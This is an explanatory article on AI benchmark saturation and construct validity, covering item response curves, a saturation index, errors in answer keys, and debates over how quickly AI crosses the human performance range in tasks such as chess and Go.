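# Benchmark saturation and whether AI capability is one scale or many

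## Benchmarks, constructs and test ceilings

A benchmark is saturated when the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems all score so close to the top that their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. To track progress for longer, researchers have to replace the test or find a way to link old tests to new ones.

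How well they can do so depends on what the tests measure. If scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge all reflect one underlying capability, results on some tests help predict results on the others, including tests nobody has run yet. If the scores reflect separate abilities, a system may reach the top of one test and stay far below it on another for years. Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from psychological and educational testing.

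### A benchmark and its ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An invented example, the Hundred Sums, has 100 written arithmetic problems, each with a short numerical answer. A system's score is the percentage of problems for which its answer exactly matches the answer key.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

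If the answer key for the Hundred Sums has two wrong answers, a system that does every sum correctly will score 98%, and it could reach 100% only by reproducing those errors. The ceiling of a test is the highest score it can in practice yield, here 98%. A test can also have a floor. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing on questions with four options earns about 25%, so a four-option version of the Hundred Sums would have a usable range of roughly 25% to 98%.

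A test's ceiling limits the score a system can get, so systems with very different abilities can score the same. If the hardest problem on an arithmetic test is a product of two three-digit numbers, a system that can multiply numbers only up to that size and a system that can multiply fifty-digit numbers will both score 98%.

### Score, construct and use

People usually want a system for work such as keeping accounts or checking invoices, not for its score on the Hundred Sums. The score is meant to reflect the arithmetic ability that such work requires, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and AI researchers have since extended the idea to machines. Kearns (2025),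 in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticizes his field for tending to report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. He points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file taxes or price insurance, and care little about any particular mathematics benchmark.

A benchmark score can understate or overstate the construct it is meant to measure. A system that adds perfectly will lose marks if it writes "1,204" where the key has "1204", an example of what Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, called construct-irrelevant difficulty. He called the opposite problem construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a system that adds badly gains marks because the questions and answers were in its training data. Even when a score reflects the construct accurately,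 the construct may not be enough for the intended use, since a system with flawless arithmetic may still misread a tax form.

Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the intended ability and nothing else. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning given to a score, not of the test itself. A high score on the Hundred Sums, for example, may be good evidence that a system can add and multiply but poor evidence that it can do mathematics.

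Several kinds of evidence can together validate a measure of an unobservable construct, even when no single standard is beyond doubt. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with the history of the thermometer. People began with a vague notion of hotness based on touch. The height of a mercury column does not look like hotness, but it rose and fell with what people felt, different observers agreed on the reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading every time. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why. By then scientists trusted the thermometer over touch, though touch had been the original standard. Testers distinguish four kinds of evidence for a construct.

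Content validity concerns whether a test's tasks represent the whole construct or only the part that is easy to test. If the Hundred Sums contained only additions, it would fail as a test of arithmetic. Bean and colleagues give a less obvious example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and performance on them would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers.

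A test has criterion validity when its scores correlate with an outside result that people care about. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may still predict something he does care about. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) names real-world deployment performance as the result to predict. The Hundred Sums would have criterion validity if systems with higher scores went on to make fewer bookkeeping errors.

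Convergent validity requires that scores on tests of the same construct correlate. MATH is a set of competition problems, and FrontierMath is a set of much harder ones. Kearns argues that if both measure mathematical skill, a system that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

Agreement between tests of the same construct means little if all tests agree with one another. Discriminant validity is the further requirement that a test correlate less with tests of other constructs than with tests of its own. If MATH scores tracked FrontierMath scores no better than they tracked scores on a geography quiz, there would be no grounds, Kearns says, for treating mathematical reasoning as a separate ability.

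BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, shows how a test can fail to measure what it is supposed to. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased system might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

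Checks like this are far from routine. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

### Fixed standards, rankings and why human tests have a top

A raw score means little until someone compares it with something. Testers call a score criterion-referenced when they compare it with a fixed standard, and norm-referenced when they rank it within a human population. James Popham, an education researcher, illustrates the difference in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) with a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90% of them correctly has mastered 90% of the list, however others score, but might stand at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on the comparison group. Popham adds that the labels apply to the interpretation of a score, not to the test, since one test can support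 both interpretations.

IQ is a familiar norm-referenced score. On the WISC-V, a widely used intelligence test for children, the average is 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 15. Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Report* explains that a percentile rank of 92 means a child did as well as or better than about 92% of children her age in the reference sample. AI benchmarks mostly report the percentage correct, a fixed standard, but people often compare it with a human average or an expert's score.

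Rankings fail when scores bunch at the top, and teachers ran into this problem long before AI researchers did. According to Popham, the psychologist Robert Glaser worked in the late 1950s on programmed instruction, a method of teaching in small, carefully revised steps. It worked so well that students saturated the test. Nearly all of them scored close to the maximum, and comparisons between them were no longer useful. In response, Glaser proposed criterion-referenced measurement in 1963.

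Tests for ranking people have a maximum score partly because they have to be short. ASCD's *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999) puts the usual length of an American achievement test at 40 to 50 questions per subject, sometimes fewer, so each question has to help spread people out. If a share p of test-takers gets a question right, the variance of the marks on that question is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed, and falls to 0.09 when 90% succeed and to zero when everyone or no one does. Test makers therefore prefer questions that 40% to 60% of people answer correctly, and they usually drop those that 80% or more get right. A question too hard for any human would also be useless for ranking people, so the scale stops near the level of the best human performers.

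The highest possible score on an IQ test reflects its questions and norm tables, not a limit to intelligence, and publishers can raise it. Pearson's *WISC–V Technical Report 6* describes extended norms that raise the highest composite score to 210, which the company produced after requests from an association for gifted children. That score is more than seven standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the normal curve exactly, fewer than one person in a trillion would reach it, so it can hardly be a literal rank among living children.

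### The item response curve

Percentages from different tests are not comparable as they stand: 60% on a hard test may take more ability than 95% on an easy one. Educational testers deal with this through item response theory, which lets them compare students who sat different exams. An item response model is one in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the test-taker's capability and the task's difficulty. In its common form,

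score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the capability of the system and D the difficulty of the test. When the two are equal the gap is zero, σ(0) is one half, and the expected score is 50%. As C rises the score traces an S: almost flat while the test is far too hard, steep around D, and almost flat again near the top. The third quantity, α, is the discrimination, which sets how steep the middle of the S is. (It has nothing to do with discriminant validity, in spite of the name.)

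Testers traditionally fit such a curve to each question. Ho and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fit one to each whole benchmark. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) also points out this difference. Ho and colleagues' formula runs from 0% to 100%. If a test has a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%, the S-curve has to be rescaled to fit between those limits, and D then marks its midpoint.

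Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different discrimination.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at C = 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at C = 145 | 49% | 48% |
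| Expected score at C = 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in C needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

A steep benchmark separates systems of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range, and it saturates soon after systems begin to succeed on it. The flat top of the curve matters even more here, because a small error in a score near the ceiling becomes a large error in the estimate of C. On the ARC-AGI curve, a gain of one percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 index points of capability near the middle, but to more than three between 98% and 99%.

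C has no maximum. Epoch AI sets its zero and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measuring everything else against those two. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad capability, but the index does not rank systems within a human population.

### Two accounts of what the tests measure

The formula has one C for each system, whatever the subject of the test. The two accounts disagree about whether that is reasonable.

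On the single-scale account, one general capability explains most differences in test scores between AI systems. Benchmarks then differ mainly in their difficulty and in how steeply scores rise with capability.

On the construct-specific account, tests measure separate abilities, each with its own rate of progress and ceiling. Describing a system then requires several values of C, and one can rise without another rising.

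Few people hold either view in its pure form. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot cleanly capture capability, and they use one because it is the simplest thing to try. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most humans score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and near chance on tests like GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. No single C can reproduce this pattern, because every curve in the formula rises with C, so the ARC-AGI results would put humans above those models and the GPQA results would put them below. This counts against placing humans and machines on one scale, but a single scale could still fit the machines alone. Among AI models, Desai and colleagues found that rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as tests of the same kind agreed with one another.

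The choice between the two accounts matters most for forecasting. Suppose a new system scores 90% on ARC-AGI. On the single-scale account, its C is about 156, and the WeirdML curve gives an expected score of about 70% on that test. A few saturated benchmarks can also help with forecasting. Their final scores reveal little about how far the best systems now exceed them, but the rate at which scores rose shows how fast C has been growing, and the difficulties of the remaining tests then indicate which will saturate next. On the construct-specific account, the ARC-AGI result measures only the ability to solve that kind of puzzle. It supports the 70% forecast only if WeirdML draws on the same ability, and the pace at which one set of tests saturated is no guide to the rest.

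## When a benchmark counts as saturated

Researchers use "saturated" in at least three senses. It can mean that AI systems have matched a human score on the benchmark, that they have passed a fixed score such as 90%, or that the best systems score so alike that the results no longer show which is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the third sense in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and leave human scores out of their definition. A single benchmark can reach these three points a year or more apart.

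### Human scores, fixed scores and separation

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows that a benchmark can remain useful after models pass human experts. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of its 448 questions right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). When the test came out, GPT-4 got 39% on GPQA Diamond, its hardest subset of 198 questions. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the benchmarking company Vals AI, lists OpenAI's o1 at 73%, above the experts' figure. The test kept separating new systems for about another twenty points. The same page lists o3 at 84% and GPT-5.2 at 92%, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release.

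The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. The experts' score rises from 65% to 74%, slightly above o1's, if one discounts the questions they later recognized as flawed. Both percentages are for the full set of 448 questions. GPQA's Diamond subset was built from questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly, so 65% probably understates what experts can do on it, yet Artificial Analysis shows that figure beside its Diamond results. Akhtar and colleagues avoid human baselines partly because these are so often missing or inconsistent. They add that systems can still differ measurably after passing human level, as happened on GPQA.

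A fixed score is easier to apply. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when the best systems exceed 90%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 models at recognizing what a user's request is for, treats a test set as saturated when more than half of the models exceed 80%. On one of its test sets, SNIPS, 32 of the 41 do. They include the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, which scores 85% on SNIPS but very poorly on the other sets, so SNIPS does seem to be saturated.

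But a rule of this kind depends on which models are compared. On Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, 70 of 138 models score above 80%, just over half. If two more weak models were added, the benchmark would no longer count as saturated, even though the test and the best systems would be the same.

A fixed score also doesn't account for the length of the test. If two systems scored 95% and 96% on the Hundred Sums, they would differ by one problem out of 100, which could easily be luck. If the test had 100,000 problems, the same scores would differ by a thousand problems, far more than luck could explain, so the test would easily separate the systems even though both scored above 90%.

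Definitions based on whether a benchmark separates models avoid this difficulty. Alongside its 90% rule, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* defines a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period falls to zero. The two rules can disagree, since scores can bunch together at 60%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also defines saturation as the loss of separation, but its experiments classify individual questions. They count a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the preceding half-year all answer it correctly, so part of a benchmark can be saturated while the rest can still separate models.

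Saturation in this sense is always relative to a group of systems. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because it considers the test saturated. The top five models on its list score between 93.94% and 95.45%, a difference of three questions out of 198. But GPT-5 Mini scores 80% and GPT-5 Nano 63%, so someone choosing between small, cheap models could still learn a good deal from the test.

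A benchmark's absence from developers' reports is a weaker sign of saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, or on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems from MATH. The strongest models score close to the maximum on both tests, which may be why. But a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or because the result is unflattering.

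### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

Near the ceiling, where the response curve is almost flat, a tie reveals little about whether systems are equally capable. In the steep middle of the curve, a tie on a long and well-made test is evidence that the systems are about equally good at what it tests. Their successors may still differ in score again. Akhtar and colleagues mention reasoning models and models with access to tools as advances that can restore a stagnated benchmark's ability to separate systems.

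Stagnation can also come from the test. Random variation may swamp the differences between systems, the test may be insensitive to them, or its scoring may be faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, OpenAI found that some automatic checks rejected working solutions. Such a fault lowers the ceiling on scores, so better systems will not overcome it. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the two states are often hard to tell apart in practice, because reliable estimates of a benchmark's noise and ceiling are rare.

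### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the best systems cluster by comparing the gap between the first and fifth scores with the gap that chance might produce. The top score is s₁, the fifth score is s₅, and the number of questions is n.

Even a system of fixed ability would score a little differently on another set of questions of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score s, the formula is

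SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = n^α.

If α is 1, n_eff is simply the number of questions, and this is the textbook formula for a percentage. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which replaces n by its square root. (This α has nothing to do with the discrimination of a test, for which the response curve uses the same letter.) The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

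SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).

The normalized range is the observed gap divided by this quantity, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the five scores are identical and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

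On a benchmark with 400 questions, the best system might score 94% and the fifth best 92%. The gap is then 0.02, and s(1 − s) is 0.0564 for the best system and 0.0736 for the fifth best, which add up to 0.13. The rest of the calculation depends on α.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 20 | 400 |
| SE_Δ | √(0.13 / 20) = 0.081 | √(0.13 / 400) = 0.018 |
| R | 0.25 | 1.11 |
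| Saturation index | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Label | very high | low |

The same two scores could thus support opposite conclusions. Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest tests would have had tiny standard errors and, almost automatically, a low index. They chose the value for convenience, and no measurement showed that a 400-question test is as noisy as a 20-question test, as α = 0.5 implies.

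They checked how much the choice matters. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 hardly affected the ranking of benchmarks by saturation (the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. Using the top three systems instead of the top five also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% kept their label. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

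Setting α = 1 would not have made the labels right either. Akhtar and colleagues also state an ordinary significance test, which counts two scores as different only if R exceeds 1.96. In the example R is 1.11 even with α = 1, so the test cannot separate the first system from the fifth, yet the benchmark is still labelled "low saturation". The mismatch is not specific to this example. If five systems had exactly equal ability and chance affected each score separately, the highest score would on average exceed the lowest by about 1.6 times SE_Δ. With α = 1, a gap of that size gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark on which the top five are truly equal would usually be labelled unsaturated. With α = 0.5 and 400 questions, the same five systems would get about 0.87, which is more sensible, although it comes from overstating the noise.

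The formula suits scores averaged over a fixed set of questions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the index to seven writing benchmarks, where scores tend to reflect a judge's opinion of quality. Akhtar and colleagues caution that judge-based scores need their own noise estimates.

### Clusters below the ceiling

The definition of saturation has two conditions, but the index leaves out one of them, the distance from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any system has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top system is at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 30%.

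In Akhtar and colleagues' case studies, the top five systems on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace the questions to keep them out of training data, the top five are within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. The index for LiveBench is 0.99, higher than for MATH-500 although the scores are lower. Akhtar and colleagues call LiveBench a probable case of stagnation in their text but label it "very high saturation" in their table.

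The index is higher when scores cluster near the middle of the scale. The product s(1 − s) is largest at 50%, so the estimated noise is largest there and a given gap is smaller relative to it. In the example above, scores of 94% and 92% gave an index of 0.94, while scores of 51% and 49% on the same 400 questions would give 0.98. The higher value correctly reflects noise, since luck matters more when half the answers are wrong, but it is misleading if one reads the index as progress toward the top of the test.

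The index can be high before a benchmark's scores stop rising, as happened with GPQA Diamond. On the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues recorded, the top five scores run from 87.7% for Grok 4 down to 82.9%. With 198 questions and α = 0.5, these scores give an index of 0.88, or "high". (Their table lists 564 questions for the Diamond subset, which would give 0.80, also high.) The best score has since risen by more than eight points. The same calculation on Vals AI's final list gives 0.97, and those scores are close to 100%.

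A user of the index therefore has to look at the scores too. A high index indicates saturation if the scores are near a known ceiling, and stagnation if they are well below it.

### A study of sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A search of highly cited papers added two more. The team kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and reasonably current results for several models. Those from developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of the 61. The team then added some benchmarks, including multilingual ones, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and who wrote the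 questions.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Because of how the index works, the 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench. The count also depends on α. A larger α means less assumed noise and a lower index for every benchmark, so with α = 1 the count could only have stayed the same or fallen.

The sample is also not typical of all benchmarks, because it consists largely of tests that developers like to report. Some of the most thoroughly saturated tests may be missing, since developers tend to drop tests once their models reach top scores, and the sample excluded benchmarks without recent results.

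A regression is a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each property while holding the others fixed. In a regression, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index, though both findings are weaker than they sound.

In the simple comparison by age, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce one as large. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, therefore calls the trend suggestive, not a law of benchmark aging. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their systems to any test that stays fixed for long, but say their data cannot establish the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that the older tests are easier because people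 wrote them for weaker systems. The regression did not include a measure of difficulty, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula includes the number of questions, n. If the benchmark in the example had 40,000 questions instead of 400, with the same scores of 94% and 92%, its index would fall from 0.94 to 0.54. But more questions also make it possible to detect smaller differences between systems, which is useful in practice.

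Several properties that people expect to protect a benchmark made no detectable difference:

- **Private test sets.** Keeping the questions secret should stop systems from learning the answers in training. The conference abstract of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* reports that hiding test data has "no protective effect". But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. One more saturated benchmark among the four would change their rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed even a large benefit.
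- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks that require a written answer were about as saturated as the 28 that offer a fixed set of options.
- **Varied wording.** Benchmarks that generate their questions from a template did not differ significantly from the others (p = 0.10, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require less than 0.05).
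- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to that.

Popularity did not explain saturation either. Benchmarks with more citations had a higher average index, but the relationship was no longer significant after controlling for age (p = 0.12). The growth rate of citations (p = 0.37) and the number of appearances in developers' reports (p = 0.73) were not significantly related to saturation.

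The most encouraging result is that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. Some, including ARC-AGI, were still unsaturated in the data despite years of use. The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The crowdsourced benchmarks were significantly older on average (p = 0.0017), and Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert-driven design "may improve robustness to saturation". Experts may also write harder questions, and GPQA, for which specialists checked one another's work, would fit either explanation.

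### Wrong answer keys and the real ceiling

Telling saturation from stagnation requires knowing the benchmark's ceiling, which is often below 100%. The two wrong answers in the key to the Hundred Sums lowered its ceiling to 98%. In general, if a share e of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 1 − e.

The ceiling of 1 − e is approximate, because a system can still earn a mark on a flawed question if the flaw is predictable, such as an obvious misprint that every careful reader corrects in the same way. A system that saw the answer key in training can also score above 1 − e by repeating the key's mistakes, so a score above the estimated ceiling is a reason to suspect that the key was in the training data.

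Such errors are common. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centered language model, cites an estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. It also notes that wrong answer keys limit scores on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic counterpart of MMLU, to about 96%. For MMLU itself, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reviewed 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects and estimated an error rate of 6.49%. If a system loses a mark for each of these errors, the ceiling is about 93.5%, and a system that scores 91% has nearly reached it. The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. The reviewers found fault with 57% of the virology questions, so a virologist who knew every answer might score below 50% on that section.

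An audit of FrontierMath, whose problems typically take a specialist several hours, flagged far more errors than Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had assumed. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and assumed 10% to be cautious. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the team corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

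If each of those errors had lost the solver a mark, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 58% on the original version. Excellent systems stuck at that level would have appeared to have stalled with more than 40 points still to gain, when in fact they had reached the highest achievable score. After the correction, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported higher scores for all models, with Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

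The order of the models on FrontierMath stayed much the same, as one would expect if wrong answer keys lower every model's score by about the same amount. A faulty test can therefore rank systems correctly while misrepresenting how much room for improvement is left. On several MMLU subjects, however, correcting the errors changed the ranking. This is unsurprising near the ceiling, where a few bad questions can outnumber the questions on which the top systems differ.

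Audits can also miss defective questions. *Jais 3* describes a review of 15 benchmark sets that removed 6.0% of the questions from one Arabic version of MMLU and 1.0% from an Arabic version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The review could not detect a defect in any question that all the selected models answered "correctly", so an error in the answer key stays in the test if the models all make the same mistake.

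Errors in answer keys do not account for everything the best systems still get wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed as many errors and ambiguities as they could from questions in fifteen popular benchmarks. Leading models still failed on some of the cleaned questions, including elementary-school word problems, and the failures followed previously unidentified patterns.

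## The argument that AI will soon reach the top of the human range

AI systems have passed human experts on GPQA and on a growing number of other tests. Some writers expect them to do the same on nearly every test that people take, and soon. Their reasoning concerns the human range, which is the span of scores from weak to best human performers. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. One scale of capability fits both humans and AI systems.
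2. The human range on this scale is short compared with the pace of AI progress.
3. AI progress will continue at that pace.
4. The top score on a test marks the top of human ability.

If a single scale measures both human and AI ability, and human ability covers only a short part of it, AI systems that keep improving will pass the best humans soon after they pass the weakest. If top scores on human tests also mark the top of human ability, these systems will then get top scores on human tests generally.

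### The village idiot and Einstein

The most disputed premise is that the human range is short. *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, argues that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence, not at opposite ends as people picture them. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long stretch of possible minds to the right. He calls the distance between the two humans "tiny, in the space of brain designs", since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A chimpanzee also has all three, so his case depends on how little any two human brains differ in other respects.

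The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was comparing people with computers the size of planets, next to which any two people look alike. Both men could be right, because the human range can be short compared with what lies above it and still be long compared with what lies below.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shares Yudkowsky's view. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). In a TED talk, he argued that AI would therefore pass through the human range quickly. It would need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond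 Ed Witten", a leading physicist (quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk).

Yudkowsky's distance is a difference in brain design, while Bostrom's is a length of time. Inferring a short time from a small design difference requires assuming that if two brains have similar designs, building the better one takes little more work than building the worse one. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this assumption. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, although some do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, an afternoon's work may make it fast, because nearly all the design effort is already in it. But an inventor whose own first car does two miles per hour may be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Similarly, the smartest humans may be better-working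 copies of a design that all humans share. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but nobody took machines surpassing dead people as a sign that they would soon surpass living ones.

Her other argument comes from genetics. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them. If many of them affect the brain, the balance between mutation and selection will keep people's intelligence spread out, however hard it is to design a better brain. The similarity of human brains is therefore poor evidence of how long AI will take to get from the weakest human level to the best.

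*The range of human intelligence* goes further than this objection and argues that the human range is wide, at least compared with the space below it. It comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI where Grace works. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. AI Impacts concedes that training and other skills may account for much of such differences. The differences are also little evidence about machines until someone measures how long machines take to progress across the same range.

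### Crossing times in five tasks

AI Impacts did this in 2020, by dating when AI entered the human range on a task and when it left at the top.

| Task | Entered the human range | Reached the top | Years from first attempt to entry | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 0 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956, by 1961 at the latest | 1994 | about 4, under 10 | about 38, over 33 |
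| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | under 19 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level) | about 0 | about 20 |
| ImageNet classification | 2012 (untrained human) | 2015 (trained human) | over 14 | 3 |

AI did not cross any of these ranges in anything like the few moments Bostrom described. But the dates vary a good deal in quality, and so do the human performers who mark the two ends of each range.

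Chess has the best scale, the Elo rating. It works much like the capability C in an item response model, because the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the human range from about 800, a beginner's rating, to 2882, the highest on record. The start date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a program at about 800 in 1957, though AI Impacts could not find his source. The end date is the year the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov is more famous, and using that date would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

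Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. The best program had a rating of 3558 by July 2020. If the early and late ratings are comparable, programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after that. As far as these figures show, progress neither stalled nor sharply accelerated when programs reached the best human level.

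AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures the crossing from a program by Arthur Samuel, who showed it on television in 1956. In 1962 the program beat a man who later became champion of Connecticut. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Chinook took the title without beating him in that match, so its level was close to the best human's and perhaps a little below. AI Impacts calls the data somewhat unreliable because it found discrepancies in the Wikipedia accounts it mostly relied on.

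Early Go programs did not play in human tournaments, so nobody rated them. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987, including guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. For the end date, Grace uses AlphaGo, which beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even slightly more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half.

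Go also shows that the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on where the range begins. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as of September 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. AI crossed most of the range of professional players in months, but it took more than thirty years if the range includes beginners.

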